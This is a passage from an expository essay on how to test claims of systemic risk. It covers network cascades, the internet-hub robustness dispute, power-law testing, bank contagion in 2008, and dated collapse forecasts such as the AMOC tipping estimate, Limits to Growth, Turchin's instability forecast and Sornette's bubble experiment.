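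Hubs, the nodes with very many links, usually make epidemics more likely, because they are easy to infect and can infect many others. But in Watts's model, networks with a few large hubs are less vulnerable to random failures than evenly linked networks with the same average number of neighbors, because one failed neighbor rarely brings down a hub. If cascades are possible, deliberately knocking out a hub is more likely to start one than a random failure is. Variation in the thresholds, by contrast, makes the network more vulnerable.

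The number of connections alone does not determine R. The tutorial *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) points out that Watts's condition combines the network's structure with the way each node responds. *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (2012) extends the condition to links of different strengths, such as loans of different sizes, and again obtains a single quantity that must exceed 1. Watts hoped that others would check which pattern of cascade sizes real systems follow, but in 2002 there was too little data.

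### The dispute over internet hubs

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási used little more than a map of the internet's links to predict how it would respond to damage. They focused on scale-free networks, in which the number of links per node, called the node's degree, follows a power law. Most nodes in such a network have only one or two links, but a few, called hubs, have a great many.

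They first simulated a scale-free network and an evenly linked one, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. They removed nodes either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average number of steps between the nodes that remained. In the scale-free network, removing 5% at random did not change this average, because most of the nodes removed had few links. Removing the most connected 5% doubled it. In the evenly linked network, it hardly mattered which nodes they removed.

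They then tried this on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not change the average distance between nodes, but removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it. Removing the most connected 3% or so, fewer than 200 nodes, broke the network into pieces. This vulnerability became known as the internet's Achilles' heel. The researchers removed every node themselves, so the test did not involve a cascade, in which one failure causes another.

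In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) checked the claim against how engineers build networks. They used Abilene, the backbone of a US academic network, whose operators published the specifications of every router and link. Fast long-distance links joined its routers in 11 cities. The only hubs, meaning routers with many connections, were at the edge of the network, where they served local users.

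This design follows from the limits of routers and the cost of cables. A router can process only so much data per second, so the more connections it has, the less each can carry. Long cables are expensive, so operators combine the traffic of many users at the edge of the network and send it over a few fast links. A central router needs those fast links, so it has capacity for only a few.

Doyle and colleagues also drew four small networks with the same list of degrees but different arrangements of links. One had its hubs at the center, and another imitated Abilene. With the same limits on its routers, the Abilene-like network could carry more than 100 times as much traffic as the one with central hubs. The researchers then removed about 20% of the routers, one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss would do the most damage, and rerouted the traffic. The network with central hubs was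 fragile, as Albert and colleagues had predicted, but the Abilene-like network was robust, and after substantial damage it still carried more traffic than the other did intact. Since both had the same degrees, a power law in the degrees does not by itself imply that a network has an Achilles' heel.

They also explain why earlier researchers had missed such networks. Engineers don't connect routers at random, but most models of scale-free networks add links by a random process, which almost never produces anything like the Abilene design.

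The comparison has some weaknesses. Doyle and colleagues designed the Abilene-like network themselves as a toy model. They report that commercial networks led them to the same conclusions, but the companies did not let them publish the details. The two sides also mapped different things. A node on Albert and colleagues' map is a whole network run by one organization, such as an internet provider with routers in many cities. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, which Doyle and colleagues cite for the mathematics, discusses what it would mean to "attack and disable" a provider such as Sprintlink on a map of business relationships. It calls physical attacks at this level largely meaningless and adds that a rigorous test would have to include how networks detect a lost connection and route around it.

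This answers worries about bombs or cut cables well, but a faulty software update could still take a whole provider offline at once. The dispute also reached a mailing list for network operators, where sgorman1 (2005), a subscriber posting from George Mason University, agreed in *Re: The Internet is not scale-free* that the scale-free model had failed, but had not yet seen the empirical work refuted.

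Doyle and colleagues thought the internet's main weakness was parts that keep running but misbehave, as when a computer worm or a hijacker exploits the network's own rules. The internet copes well with parts that stop working, because the others route around them. A map of links shows very little of this. Doyle and colleagues also published their conclusion about routers in 2005, before a few cloud companies hosted so much of the web.

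Albert and colleagues had nevertheless made a claim specific enough for engineers to check. The evidence is strongly against it for the routers, but it remains a reasonable worry about whole providers, where the map alone isn't enough to test it.

### How to test for a power law

Researchers have also disagreed about whether most real networks are scale-free. Early studies often plotted degrees on logarithmic axes and looked for the straight line that a power law produces. But other distributions can look nearly straight over the range the data cover. One is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve.

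In 2009, Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman published a stricter procedure for testing whether data follow a power law. An analyst first finds the power law that best fits the upper end of the data. She then simulates data from that power law to see whether random variation could explain how far the real data stray from it. Finally, she uses a likelihood ratio to compare the power law with rivals such as the log-normal, because a rival can fit better even when the data are compatible with a power law.

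*Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2018) applied this procedure to 927 network data sets. Only 4% met its strictest definition, which required, among other things, at least 50 nodes in the part of the data that followed the power law, an exponent between 2 and 3, and almost no cases in which a rival distribution fitted better. About half (52%) met the weakest definition, which required only that no rival fitted clearly better in at least half of the networks extracted from the data set. In the version published in 2019, the log-normal fitted most networks at least as well as a power law. More than half of the data sets were biological, so these percentages may not apply to networks in general.

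Several groups objected that the standard was too strict. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, compared looking for a pure power law in real data to expecting Newton's laws to hold perfectly in a world with friction. Even the best-known model for growing scale-free networks doesn't produce a pure power law. Under their looser definition, which requires only the far end of the distribution to approach a power law, 49% of the undirected networks they examined qualified. *A Bayesian model for sparse graphs with flexible degree distribution and overlapping* (2018) agrees that the idea needs rigorous testing and that scale-free networks may be rarer than people thought, but argues that a test on a network of limited size will often reject a pure power law even if the process that built the network is scale-free. *True scale-free networks hidden by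 finite size effects* (2019) compared networks with smaller samples drawn from them and concluded that many do show the expected pattern.

The looser definition is more realistic, but much harder to test. Voitalov and colleagues themselves say that no hypothesis test is possible for it. The definition concerns what happens as degrees grow without limit, but any real network is finite. In a sample of any given size, some distributions that meet the definition look as though they don't, and some that don't meet it look as though they do. Voitalov and colleagues therefore run several estimation methods, and say that a network's degrees follow a power law if every estimate passes a cutoff that they describe as completely arbitrary. This is a sensible way to describe data, but data from a finite network could never refute the claim that its degrees follow a power law in this sense.

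Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, thinks that adjusting the terminology would remove much of the controversy. The answer also matters less for systemic risk than one might expect, because Doyle and colleagues' networks had identical degrees but opposite weaknesses. Even a perfect fit to a power law would therefore not show whether losing the hubs is dangerous.

### Banks before and during 2008

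Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, and the ecologist Robert May compared banks to species in a food web in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011). In 1972, May had shown that a large random ecosystem is stable only if

s × √(nC) < 1

where n is the number of species, C is the share of pairs that interact and s is the typical strength of an interaction. With a strength of 0.2 and a tenth of the pairs interacting, the limit is 250 species. Many ecologists had expected complexity to make ecosystems more stable, so this was a surprise.

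However, the formula does not show that more loans between banks are dangerous. If banks double their number of links and halve the size of each loan, C doubles and s might halve, which makes the left side smaller. The comparison with food webs also leaves out central banks. Haldane and May's more useful point was that if every bank reduces its own risk by buying the same mix of assets, they will all lose money at the same time if those assets fall in value.

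Researchers have tested the simplest form of contagion with records of actual loans. They suppose that one bank fails, subtract its unpaid debts from the capital of the banks that lent to it, and repeat this for each bank that fails as a result until no more do. Craig Furfine did this with overnight loans between US banks, and in 2003 called the risk of contagion economically small. In 2006, Helmut Elsinger, Alfred Lehar and Martin Summer reported that banks holding similar investments were a greater source of systemic risk in Austria than loans between banks, and that contagion was rare but could destroy a large part of the banking system when it occurred. Christian Upper reviewed studies of this kind in 2011 and reached much the same conclusion. He warned that these studies rest on very strong assumptions, including that banks do nothing while the losses spread.

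Banks' responses to spreading losses were a large part of the 2008 crisis. Many banks had high leverage, meaning they held many dollars of assets for each dollar of their own capital. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 5, so its leverage is 20. If its assets lose 1% of their value, it has assets of 99 and capital of 4. To bring its leverage back to 20, it must shrink to 80 by selling assets worth 19. A bank with the same assets but leverage of 10 would have to sell only 9 after the same loss.

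Sales like these can push down the price of assets that other banks also hold, which is called a fire sale. Fire sales too have a reproduction number, which is the further percentage fall in price that each 1% fall causes. If it stays at 0.5, an initial fall of 1% grows to 2% in total. If it is above 1, each fall is larger than the last until new buyers arrive or a central bank steps in. A bank can fail this way even if it lent nothing to the bank that failed first.

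Loss of funding was the other important channel. Investment banks such as Lehman Brothers financed long-term assets with loans they had to renew constantly, often every day, so they could run out of cash as soon as lenders became nervous. After Lehman filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund with just over 1% of its assets in Lehman debt, could no longer pay its investors the full dollar per share they expected. Investors then withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars from similar funds, most of which had lost little or nothing on Lehman, and the US government had to guarantee the funds. A simulation that included only losses on loans would have left out nearly all of this.

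The US government rescued the insurer AIG the day after Lehman's bankruptcy in 2008, partly because so many banks relied on its promises to cover their losses. Nobody knows how many banks would have failed without the rescue, so we can't conclude that default contagion was harmless in 2008. The simulations suggest that most single failures would not have spread through loans alone, but they are much weaker evidence about what would have happened if a firm like AIG had failed in the middle of a panic.

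Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Its failure endangered other US banks with many uninsured deposits, or with large losses on bonds they still held, much more than it endangered banks that had lent Silicon Valley Bank money. A map of loans between banks would therefore not have been enough to identify the banks most at risk.

Writers still often describe financial risk in more general terms. Castellano (2024) argues in *Don't Call It a Failure* that crises arise from the complex dynamics of finance itself, and that both loosening and tightening regulation can do harm if regulators neglect those dynamics. He may be right, and his proposal to prepare for financial crises as governments prepare for other disasters doesn't depend on predicting them. But if a crisis after looser rules and a crisis after tighter rules both fit the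 argument, neither can be evidence for it. Hommes (2017) makes the more specific claim in *Complexity Theory and Financial Regulation* that a detailed model of lending between Dutch banks could have detected a change in the network in 2005, three years before the crisis. As with other warning signals found in hindsight, the value of this one depends on how often such changes occur without a crisis.

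### Which measurements make a prediction

The most direct approach is to measure R. In a system where cascades die out, R equals the share of failures that another failure caused. If a grid operator records 200 failures and traces 180 of them to earlier ones, R is about 0.9. Even with 200 failures, the estimate is uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction if the Poisson assumption holds. Within that range, the average cascade is about 6 failures if R is 0.83 and about 33 if R is 0.97. Two substations may fail because of the same storm, just as two banks may fail because of the same recession. Counting those failures as a cascade would make the estimate of R too high.

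An estimate from past failures also covers only the mechanisms that were active at the time. On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. In many blackouts, one line fails and its load shifts to others, which then fail too. In this one, voltage rose too high and power plants disconnected, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more plants, according to an October 2025 report by the expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The panel knew of no earlier blackout in the continental European grid with this sequence. A study of overloaded lines alone could have missed this risk, even if its measurements were accurate.

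To predict R under new conditions, an analyst has to know what passes along each connection, how much of it passes, and how much each part can take before it fails. For loans between banks, that means the size of each loan, the share that lenders would recover, and each lender's capital. For a fire sale, the analyst needs to know which banks hold the same assets and how far prices fall when they sell. For a run, the analyst needs to know how much short-term money can leave, how quickly, and how much cash the bank could raise in that time. For internet routers, the relevant measurements are spare capacity and which alternative routes work. All of these calculations also use the number of connections, but that number can't replace any of the other measurements.

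## Forecasts that put a date on collapse

Some modelers predict when a system will fail, as well as warning that it is fragile. Four well-known forecasts concern an ocean circulation, the world economy, political unrest in rich countries, and financial bubbles. Critics could check each forecast to some extent, though often less than its date suggests.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Fresh water from rain and melting ice makes the surface water lighter, so it sinks less readily and the circulation weakens. A weaker circulation brings less salt north, which makes the surface even fresher. This feedback could produce a fold, and many climate models show a collapse with hysteresis when modelers slowly add enough fresh water.

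Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, tried to estimate when the circulation would collapse. Instruments have measured it continuously only since 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures from part of the North Atlantic between 1870 and 2020 as a substitute. They subtracted twice the average warming of the world's sea surface to remove the effect of global warming.

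The Ditlevsens assumed that this record follows the fold model, with conditions constant until 1924 and worsening at a steady pace since then. They estimated the recovery rate from the variance of the record. Under the model, the square of that rate should fall in a straight line to zero at the threshold. Variance and autocorrelation had both been above their earlier range since about 1970. When they extended the straight line, it reached zero in 2057. They also looked for the version of the model that makes the whole record most probable, which gave 2065, with a 95% confidence interval from 2037 to 2109.

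A simplified version of the first method shows how sensitive the date is to the rise in variance. It assigns the variance between 1970 and 2020 to the midpoint, 1995, 71 years after 1924. If the variance is v times its old level, the squared recovery rate has fallen to 1/v² of its old level, and a straight line through the two values of the squared rate reaches zero 71/(1 − 1/v²) years after 1924.

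| Rise in variance by 1995 | Year the line reaches zero |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2041 |
| 46% | 2058 |
| 30% | 2098 |
| 20% | 2156 |
| 10% | 2333 |

A variance estimated from fifty years of this record is typically off by about 14%, according to the Ditlevsens' formula, so a true rise of 30% could easily be measured as 46%. Their estimate is steadier because they used more than fifty years of the record, but it depends on the same straight line.

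The Ditlevsens obtained the interval by simulating 1,000 records from the fitted fold model and estimating a date from each. Because every simulated record came from a system heading for a fold, the interval measures only how far chance could move the date if the model is right. They acknowledged that the true uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are at work, and that the collapse might be only partial. They still wrote that they predicted the tipping "with high confidence".

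The interval has also changed without any new temperature data. The preprint by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave 2034–2128, and the version published that July gave 2025–2095, the dates The Conversation reported in an interview with them. A reader then found a mistake in the code, and *Author Correction* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2025) moved the estimate by eight years, giving the present interval. Publishing the code made it possible to find the mistake. But an interval 70 years wide that can shift by more than a decade without new data is less reliable than it looks.

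### A date for a system that cannot tip

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the method on simulated systems for which they knew the right answer. One had no tipping point, but it had a downward trend and random shocks that became more persistent over time. They produced 10,000 records from it, and the Ditlevsens' second method gave a collapse date for every one.

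If the method produces a date whether or not a system can tip, then a date for the Atlantic is not evidence that the circulation there can tip. Evidence for a fold has to come from elsewhere. The Ditlevsens offered some by showing that the fold equation fits the slow collapses in several climate models surprisingly well, even far from the threshold. But the threshold occurs at very different levels of fresh water in those models, and a real ocean under rapid warming may not follow the same curve.

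Even when a simulated system had a fold, the date was often wrong. The method predicted collapse too early when shocks were more persistent, and too late when measurement errors shrank over the years. It also assumes that conditions will keep worsening at the same pace. The Ditlevsens defend this assumption by noting that the logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration has risen almost linearly. Ben-Yami and colleagues reply that it would keep doing so only in an extreme scenario in which the world economy grows rapidly on fossil fuels.

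In a later preprint, *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026) examined what happens if the model can include a tipping point but doesn't have to. They replaced the fold equation with a cubic one, which may or may not have folds. The earlier example, dx/dt = c + 3x − x³, has two folds, but dx/dt = c − 3x − x³ has a single stable state for every value of c, and that state shifts smoothly as c changes.

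The cubic model fitted the temperature record at least as well as the fold model. It also did better on two standard scores that penalize extra parameters, on one of them by a margin roughly equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 12 to 1. In the version that fitted best, the circulation keeps weakening gradually and never tips. Morr and colleagues then simulated 1,000 records from this version and applied the Ditlevsens' method to them. The estimated collapse dates clustered around the middle of this century. The method can therefore give a collapse date of about 2060 for a system that will not tip but generates data much like the real record.

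They also found that the interval is too narrow even if the fold model is right. A method for computing 95% intervals should produce intervals that contain the true date in at least 95% of repeated trials, whatever that date is. In an extreme simulated case with a true date of 3924, the original code's intervals almost never contained it. The method did much better near the Ditlevsens' own estimates. But when the true date was 2174, about 15% of the simulated intervals began and ended at least as early as the published one.

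Part of the cause was that the method penalized small values of one parameter. The table shows how the result changes with this penalty and other choices. The second row comes from the Ditlevsens, and the later rows from Morr and colleagues.

| Version of the analysis | 95% range for the date |
|---|---|
| Published result, corrected | 2037–2109 |
| Global warming subtracted once instead of twice | 2075–2288 |
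| No penalty, original code | 2042–2834 |
| No penalty, revised code | 2042–5108 |
| Bayesian version with a weaker assumption about the parameter | 2055–2512 |
| Cubic model | No tipping in the best fit |

The early end of the range moves much less than the late end. If there is a fold, the record gives some reason to doubt that it is only a few years away, but little basis for telling a collapse this century from one in the distant future.

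The temperature record also has problems. Early observations were sparse, and the method used to fill the gaps pulls the missing values toward the average, which reduces the variance. The variance therefore rose partly because observations became more common. Two other temperature data sets gave dates spread over thousands of years. Morr and colleagues also say that the Ditlevsens weighted areas of ocean incorrectly and included places covered by sea ice. After correcting this, they found that the record no longer passed the Ditlevsens' test for a significant rise in variance and autocorrelation.

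Four researchers worked on both critical papers, so the papers aren't independent confirmations, although anyone can repeat the simulations. The critics also don't claim that the circulation is safe. The cubic model extrapolates from the same temperature record, so reading it as a forecast of safety would repeat the original mistake.

### What the climate models say about a collapse

Physical models of the ocean provide separate evidence, but they disagree. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) subjected 34 climate models to extreme greenhouse warming or large amounts of fresh water. The circulation weakened but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Their *Author Correction* (2025) clarified that the collapse they called unlikely this century meant a flow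 below 6 million cubic meters per second.

The northern overturning may shut down after 2100. *Corrigendum* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) amends a study of climate projections in which this happens once deep mixing of the water has collapsed. The two results are compatible if a weak circulation can continue after its northern part has stopped. In a simple ocean model that Lohmann describes, sinking can stop in one northern region and continue in another. It is unclear from the Ditlevsens' date which of these events would count as collapse.

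A flow can also fall below a chosen level without tipping. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated warming of up to 10°C in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*. The circulation became weak enough to meet the usual definitions of collapse, but it declined roughly in proportion to temperature and recovered promptly when the climate cooled. If the real circulation behaves as it did in this simulation, it could meet those definitions by 2100 even though the fold model is wrong.

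In another model, the circulation's collapse depends on how fast carbon dioxide rises, which is known as rate-induced tipping. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) reports that the circulation remained stable up to 5.5°C of warming when carbon dioxide rose very slowly, by 0.5 parts per million a year, but collapsed at about 2°C when it rose faster. There may therefore be no single critical temperature, and a date calculated from past trends would depend heavily on how fast emissions change from now on.

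Researchers even disagree about what has already happened to the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC). The preprint *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) claims that warning signals show it approaching a tipping point, while another preprint, *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026), disputes that it has weakened.

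The Ditlevsens' forecast would clearly fail if 2109 passed without a collapse and conditions had continued to worsen as they assumed. Testing it earlier is harder. If the fold comes in 2065, the variance for 1970–2020 should be about 42% above its old level, and the variance for 1985–2035 about 60% above it. That difference is no larger than the typical chance error in one of these estimates, so fifteen more years of temperature data would do little to test the forecast.

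Signals tied to a physical mechanism may work better. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) proposed tracking how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, which reached a minimum before a simulated collapse. The usual statistical signals varied with the stretch of that simulation being analyzed. In another simulation, in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the Gulf Stream near Cape Hatteras jumped 219 kilometers north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites have recorded a northward drift there since 1993 but no such jump so far. A jump would be fairly strong evidence of a coming collapse if such jumps are rare in models where the circulation survives. A simulation of one collapse can't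 establish that.

### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, an association of scientists, officials and business people. Their computer model, World3, linked population, food, industry, pollution and nonrenewable resources. In its "standard run", industry grows until it must spend more and more of its capital on extracting scarcer resources. Industrial output then falls, followed by food and services, and then population declines during the 21st century.

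*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made a conditional forecast with a deadline of about 2072. It concluded that if existing growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, most probably followed by a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industry. However, it also said that its graphs were not exact predictions for any particular year, and it left off their vertical scales. A fair test would have to check whether the trends did continue, because a defender could otherwise explain the absence of a decline by a change of policy.

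Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a critical essay on predictions of technological doom, treats the book as a failure because food, metals and fuels are more abundant today than in 1972. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that resources would soon run out, but it doesn't refute the standard run, in which output also grows for decades before it declines. The essay lists chromium among the materials that were supposed to run out. By the book's calculation, known chromium reserves would last 95 years, until 2067, if consumption kept growing by 2.6% a year. Its figure for gold was 9 years, or 29 with five times the known reserves. Both periods have passed, and mines still produce gold. The figures described how quickly growing consumption would use up a fixed stock, but new discoveries and better mining methods kept adding to the stock.

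The best-known defense of the model came from Graham Turner, a physicist at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. In 2008 he compared data for 1970–2000 with three of the book's scenarios and found that the standard run fitted best. In 2014 he updated the comparison and warned that a collapse might be near, since industrial output per person in the standard run starts to fall around 2015. Actual manufacturing output per person was higher in 2019 than in 2015. This measure isn't exactly the one in the model, but a steep worldwide fall in industry would be hard to miss. The timing of the standard run therefore looks wrong, though a later decline remains possible.

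In 2021, Gaya Herrington compared four scenarios from a more recent version of World3 with data on ten measures, including population, pollution and human welfare. The data fit two scenarios best. In one, resources are twice as large as in the standard run and pollution eventually causes a collapse. In the other, exceptional technological progress leads to a milder decline. She wrote that both imply a halt to growth within a decade or so. Neither scenario is the standard run, and only the first ends in collapse, but supporters often cite her study as confirmation of the 1972 warning.

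The more basic difficulty is that the scenarios stay close together until about the time growth stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one scenario predicts a population of 6.0 billion in a given year, another predicts 6.1 billion, and the measurement is typically off by 0.1 billion. Even a measurement of exactly 6.0 billion would favor the first scenario by less than 2 to 1. Decades of agreement with one scenario are very weak evidence for it if every scenario would have agreed about as well. The scenarios differ more in how many resources remain, but nobody knows the total stock, so each comparison has to assume one.

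Turner and Herrington also compared World3's scenarios mainly with each other. Simply extending the growth trends of 1970 would have matched much of the same data without predicting a collapse. World3 needs to be more accurate than that simple forecast, which is possible only if growth stops. Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios both predict that growth will stop fairly soon, so the next couple of decades should provide much better evidence than the last five decades have.

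### Turchin's forecast for 2020

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to mathematical models of history, wrote in a 2010 letter to *Nature* that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. His indicators for the United States were stagnating or falling real wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees, and fast-growing public debt. He added that spikes of American unrest had occurred around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another could be due around 2020.

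Turchin's explanation is that falling living standards make ordinary people easier to mobilize, while too many educated and ambitious people compete for too few positions of power. Some who lose out turn against the established order, and a government in debt has less money to satisfy or control them. He later published an index that multiplies popular distress, competition within the elite and the weakness of the state. If all three double, the index rises eightfold, but if one is close to zero, the index stays low even when the other two are high.

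The fifty-year pattern is weaker evidence than the mechanism. Three spikes give only two intervals. Turchin's database of 1,590 violent political events between 1780 and 2010 shows that the first quarter of the 19th century was peaceful, with no spike around 1820. He attributes this to a longer cycle that was then at a low point. He may be right, but it is easy to fit two overlapping cycles to little more than two centuries of data.

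In 2020 Turchin and the sociologist Andrey Korotayev assessed the forecast in the journal *PLOS ONE*. Using an international archive of political events, they found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased sharply after 2010 in the United States, Britain and several large countries in western Europe. Mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd took place before the paper was published, and a crowd stormed the US Capitol in January 2021.

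Turchin deserves credit for publishing the direction, region and decade in advance. A forecaster who expected the relative calm of the previous decades to continue would have done much worse. But Turchin did not specify in the letter how instability would be measured or what level it had to reach, so either a few more demonstrations or a civil war would have counted. He and Korotayev chose the measures afterwards from archives that rely heavily on newspaper reports, so some of the increase could reflect changes in coverage. Turchin also wrote that societies can avert disaster, which could have explained a calm decade unless he had specified which improvements to look for.

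A harder test would compare Turchin's forecast with a forecast of unrest based only on the recession. By 2010 the financial crisis had already caused mass unemployment and cuts in public spending, so someone with no theory of elites might also have expected protests. Unrest then increased in many parts of the world, including countries with very different wages, debts and numbers of graduates. The rise in Europe and America therefore favors Turchin's forecast much more strongly over a forecast of calm than over one based on the recession.

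Turchin claims to predict the pressure that makes a trigger dangerous, not triggers such as the pandemic or a particular killing. The pandemic makes this claim testable because it reached nearly every country at about the same time. Countries where his index was high beforehand should have had more unrest than countries where it was low, after allowing for how severe the disease and the restrictions were. Many historians have a broader objection to the theory. Robert Darnton wrote in a 1999 column that most historians had stopped believing in general laws. That is a reason to be cautious about the theory, but it doesn't settle whether the index can predict unrest.

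### The Financial Bubble Experiment

The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, designed their forecasts to be checked. Their theory says that traders in a bubble imitate one another, so that the price grows at an ever faster rate, with swings that become more frequent as the end approaches. They fit the following curve to past prices:

ln(price) = A + B(T − t)ᵏ + C(T − t)ᵏ × cos(w × ln(T − t) + f)

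Here t is the current date and T is the date on which the bubble is most likely to end. With B below zero and k between 0 and 1, the first two terms rise more and more steeply as t approaches T. The last term adds the swings. The method adjusts all seven quantities, including T, until the curve matches the prices.

In November 2009 the team announced that it had identified three bubbles but did not say where, because a public forecast might change the prices it was about. Instead, it published a digital fingerprint of the forecast document, a short code calculated from the file that would change if even one comma did. The team added a fourth bubble in December and released the documents in May 2010, so that anyone could recalculate the codes and confirm that nobody had edited the forecasts.

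This procedure prevents a forecaster from rewriting a forecast, but she could still seal many contradictory forecasts and open only the successful ones. To address this, the team announced how many bubbles each round contained and when it would release the document. The second round covered seven assets, with a window of likely end dates for four of them. The third covered 27, with windows for 25.

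The first four forecasts covered a Brazilian stock index, an index of European corporate bonds, gold and cotton, and the team itself reported mixed results. Gold fell by more than 10% in about two months after a record high in early December 2009, but it had passed that record by May 2010 and rose above $1,900 an ounce in 2011. The gold forecast therefore counts as a success only if a short-term drop is enough. The team's theory also allows a bubble to end without a crash, through a change in the way the price grows, which makes success easier to claim. The cotton forecast failed more clearly, since cotton's price more than doubled between December 2009 and its peak in March 2011.

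Four forecasts are too few to judge the method. Suppose that 40% of steep price rises end within a given six-month period. A forecaster with no skill would get at least two out of four right about 52% of the time. With 25 independent forecasts, she would get at least 16 right only about 1% of the time, so the third round could have been much more informative. But shares and commodities often fall together, and 25 forecasts that all depend on one market decline are closer to one forecast than to 25 independent ones. A fair test would also apply a simple rule, such as picking the assets that had risen most in the past year, to the same markets and dates.

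In 2013 David Brée, Damien Challet and Pier Paolo Peirano found that the curve's fit to past prices depends strongly on some combinations of the seven quantities and very little on others, including T. Quite different end dates can therefore fit the prices almost equally well. The researchers concluded that the usual methods for calculating a window of dates were probably too optimistic. The Atlantic forecast had a similar problem, because widely separated dates were compatible with the same temperatures.

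Sornette's other work shows how much the experimental design contributed to making the bubble forecasts testable. *A Creepy World* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2013) compares society to a material under constant stress, which seems stable for years and then suddenly breaks. It offers five undated scenarios for the future, including "muddling along", "painful adjustment" and "blood red abyss". Together, the five cover nearly everything from continued stability to disaster. The essay suggests that trust bore the stress in the Soviet Union, as fibers do in a material, but it draws that conclusion after the collapse. The bubble forecasts rest on similar ideas about sudden change, but they could be proved wrong, and at least one was.

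### How the four compare

| Forecast | Event | Date | Rival forecast | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | A threshold in the model, with no stated level of flow | 2037–2109 | None | Yes, but the interval has changed |
| *The Limits to Growth* | Decline in population and industry, with no stated size | Within about 100 years of 1972 | Mainly the model's other scenarios | Yes, but others chose the measures later |
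| Turchin | Growing instability, with no stated measure | 2010–2020 | None | Yes, but he chose the measures later |
| Financial Bubble Experiment | End of a bubble in a named asset | A window for most assets | Not in the sealed forecasts | Yes, including the release date |

The financial experiment has the best design, mainly because it can be repeated. Its forecasters could make dozens of predictions, wait a few months and count how many were right. Nobody can do that with the world economy or the Atlantic circulation, so forecasters have to find smaller events that should happen as the system approaches collapse and that a named rival theory does not predict.

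The width of a date range is a poor guide to its quality. Much of the narrowness of the Atlantic interval, which looks more scientific than Turchin's "around 2020", came from assuming a fold and choosing a particular penalty. Turchin's vaguer forecast has more evidence behind it so far, because the decade he named has passed and unrest did increase. That success does not establish his explanation, and the standard run's timing errors do not show that growth can continue forever.

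## What makes a systemic-risk claim testable

Turchin did not specify a measure of instability in his forecast, and the Ditlevsens did not specify a level of flow in theirs. A few more sentences in advance would have made both forecasts much easier to judge, and the same is true of most warnings about systemic risk. Suppose someone warns that "a failure of cloud provider X will bring down national payments." The worry is reasonable, because banks run much of their software on computers rented from X. But the claim has no date and doesn't define "bring down", and the claimant could dismiss any harmless outage as too small to be a real failure.

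### Rewriting one claim until it can fail

Anyone making a systemic-risk claim should first say which system they mean and what they would measure. Official definitions of systemic risk give little help, as Renn, Lucas and colleagues argued in *Things are different today* (2017). In 2009 the International Monetary Fund and two other international bodies defined it as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to the financial system and could have "serious negative consequences for the real economy". Renn and colleagues object that this definition doesn't specify what counts as serious or where the financial system ends. Another widely quoted definition, the breakdown of an entire system rather than of its parts, would also cover the bankruptcy of a single firm or even the lighting of a match.

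"National payments" is just as vague, since it could mean card payments, transfers, cash machines or the settling of accounts between banks. If the claimant picks card payments and instant transfers, she could count completed payments each hour and compare them with the same hour in the previous four weeks. This is safer than measuring the share of attempted payments that fail, which would miss customers who can't attempt a payment because their banking app won't open.

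She then defines payments as "down" when fewer than half the normal number go through for at least six hours in a row, and a "failure" of X as any outage of at least an hour at its data centers in the country. Neither she nor her critic can change the six-hour figure afterwards, which matters more than whether the critic thinks it is too short. She also replaces "will" with a probability of 10% a year from 2027 to 2031, or 41% for the whole period.

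The mechanism takes more work to specify. Say 35% of the country's payments pass through banks that run on X. If X and those banks' backups fail, the country still has 65% of its payments, so the total drops below half only if the failure spreads to other banks. The claimant thinks it would spread because customers would switch to cards from those other banks. If all of them did, the other banks would receive 54% more payments than usual. If those banks can handle only 20% more, they overload once about 37% of the affected customers switch.

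Her claim now depends on quantities that can be measured before a disaster. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks since January 2025 to keep registers of their technology suppliers, which should help a supervisor estimate the share of payments that depends on X. If that share were 5%, every affected customer could switch without overloading the other banks, which would be evidence against her claim.

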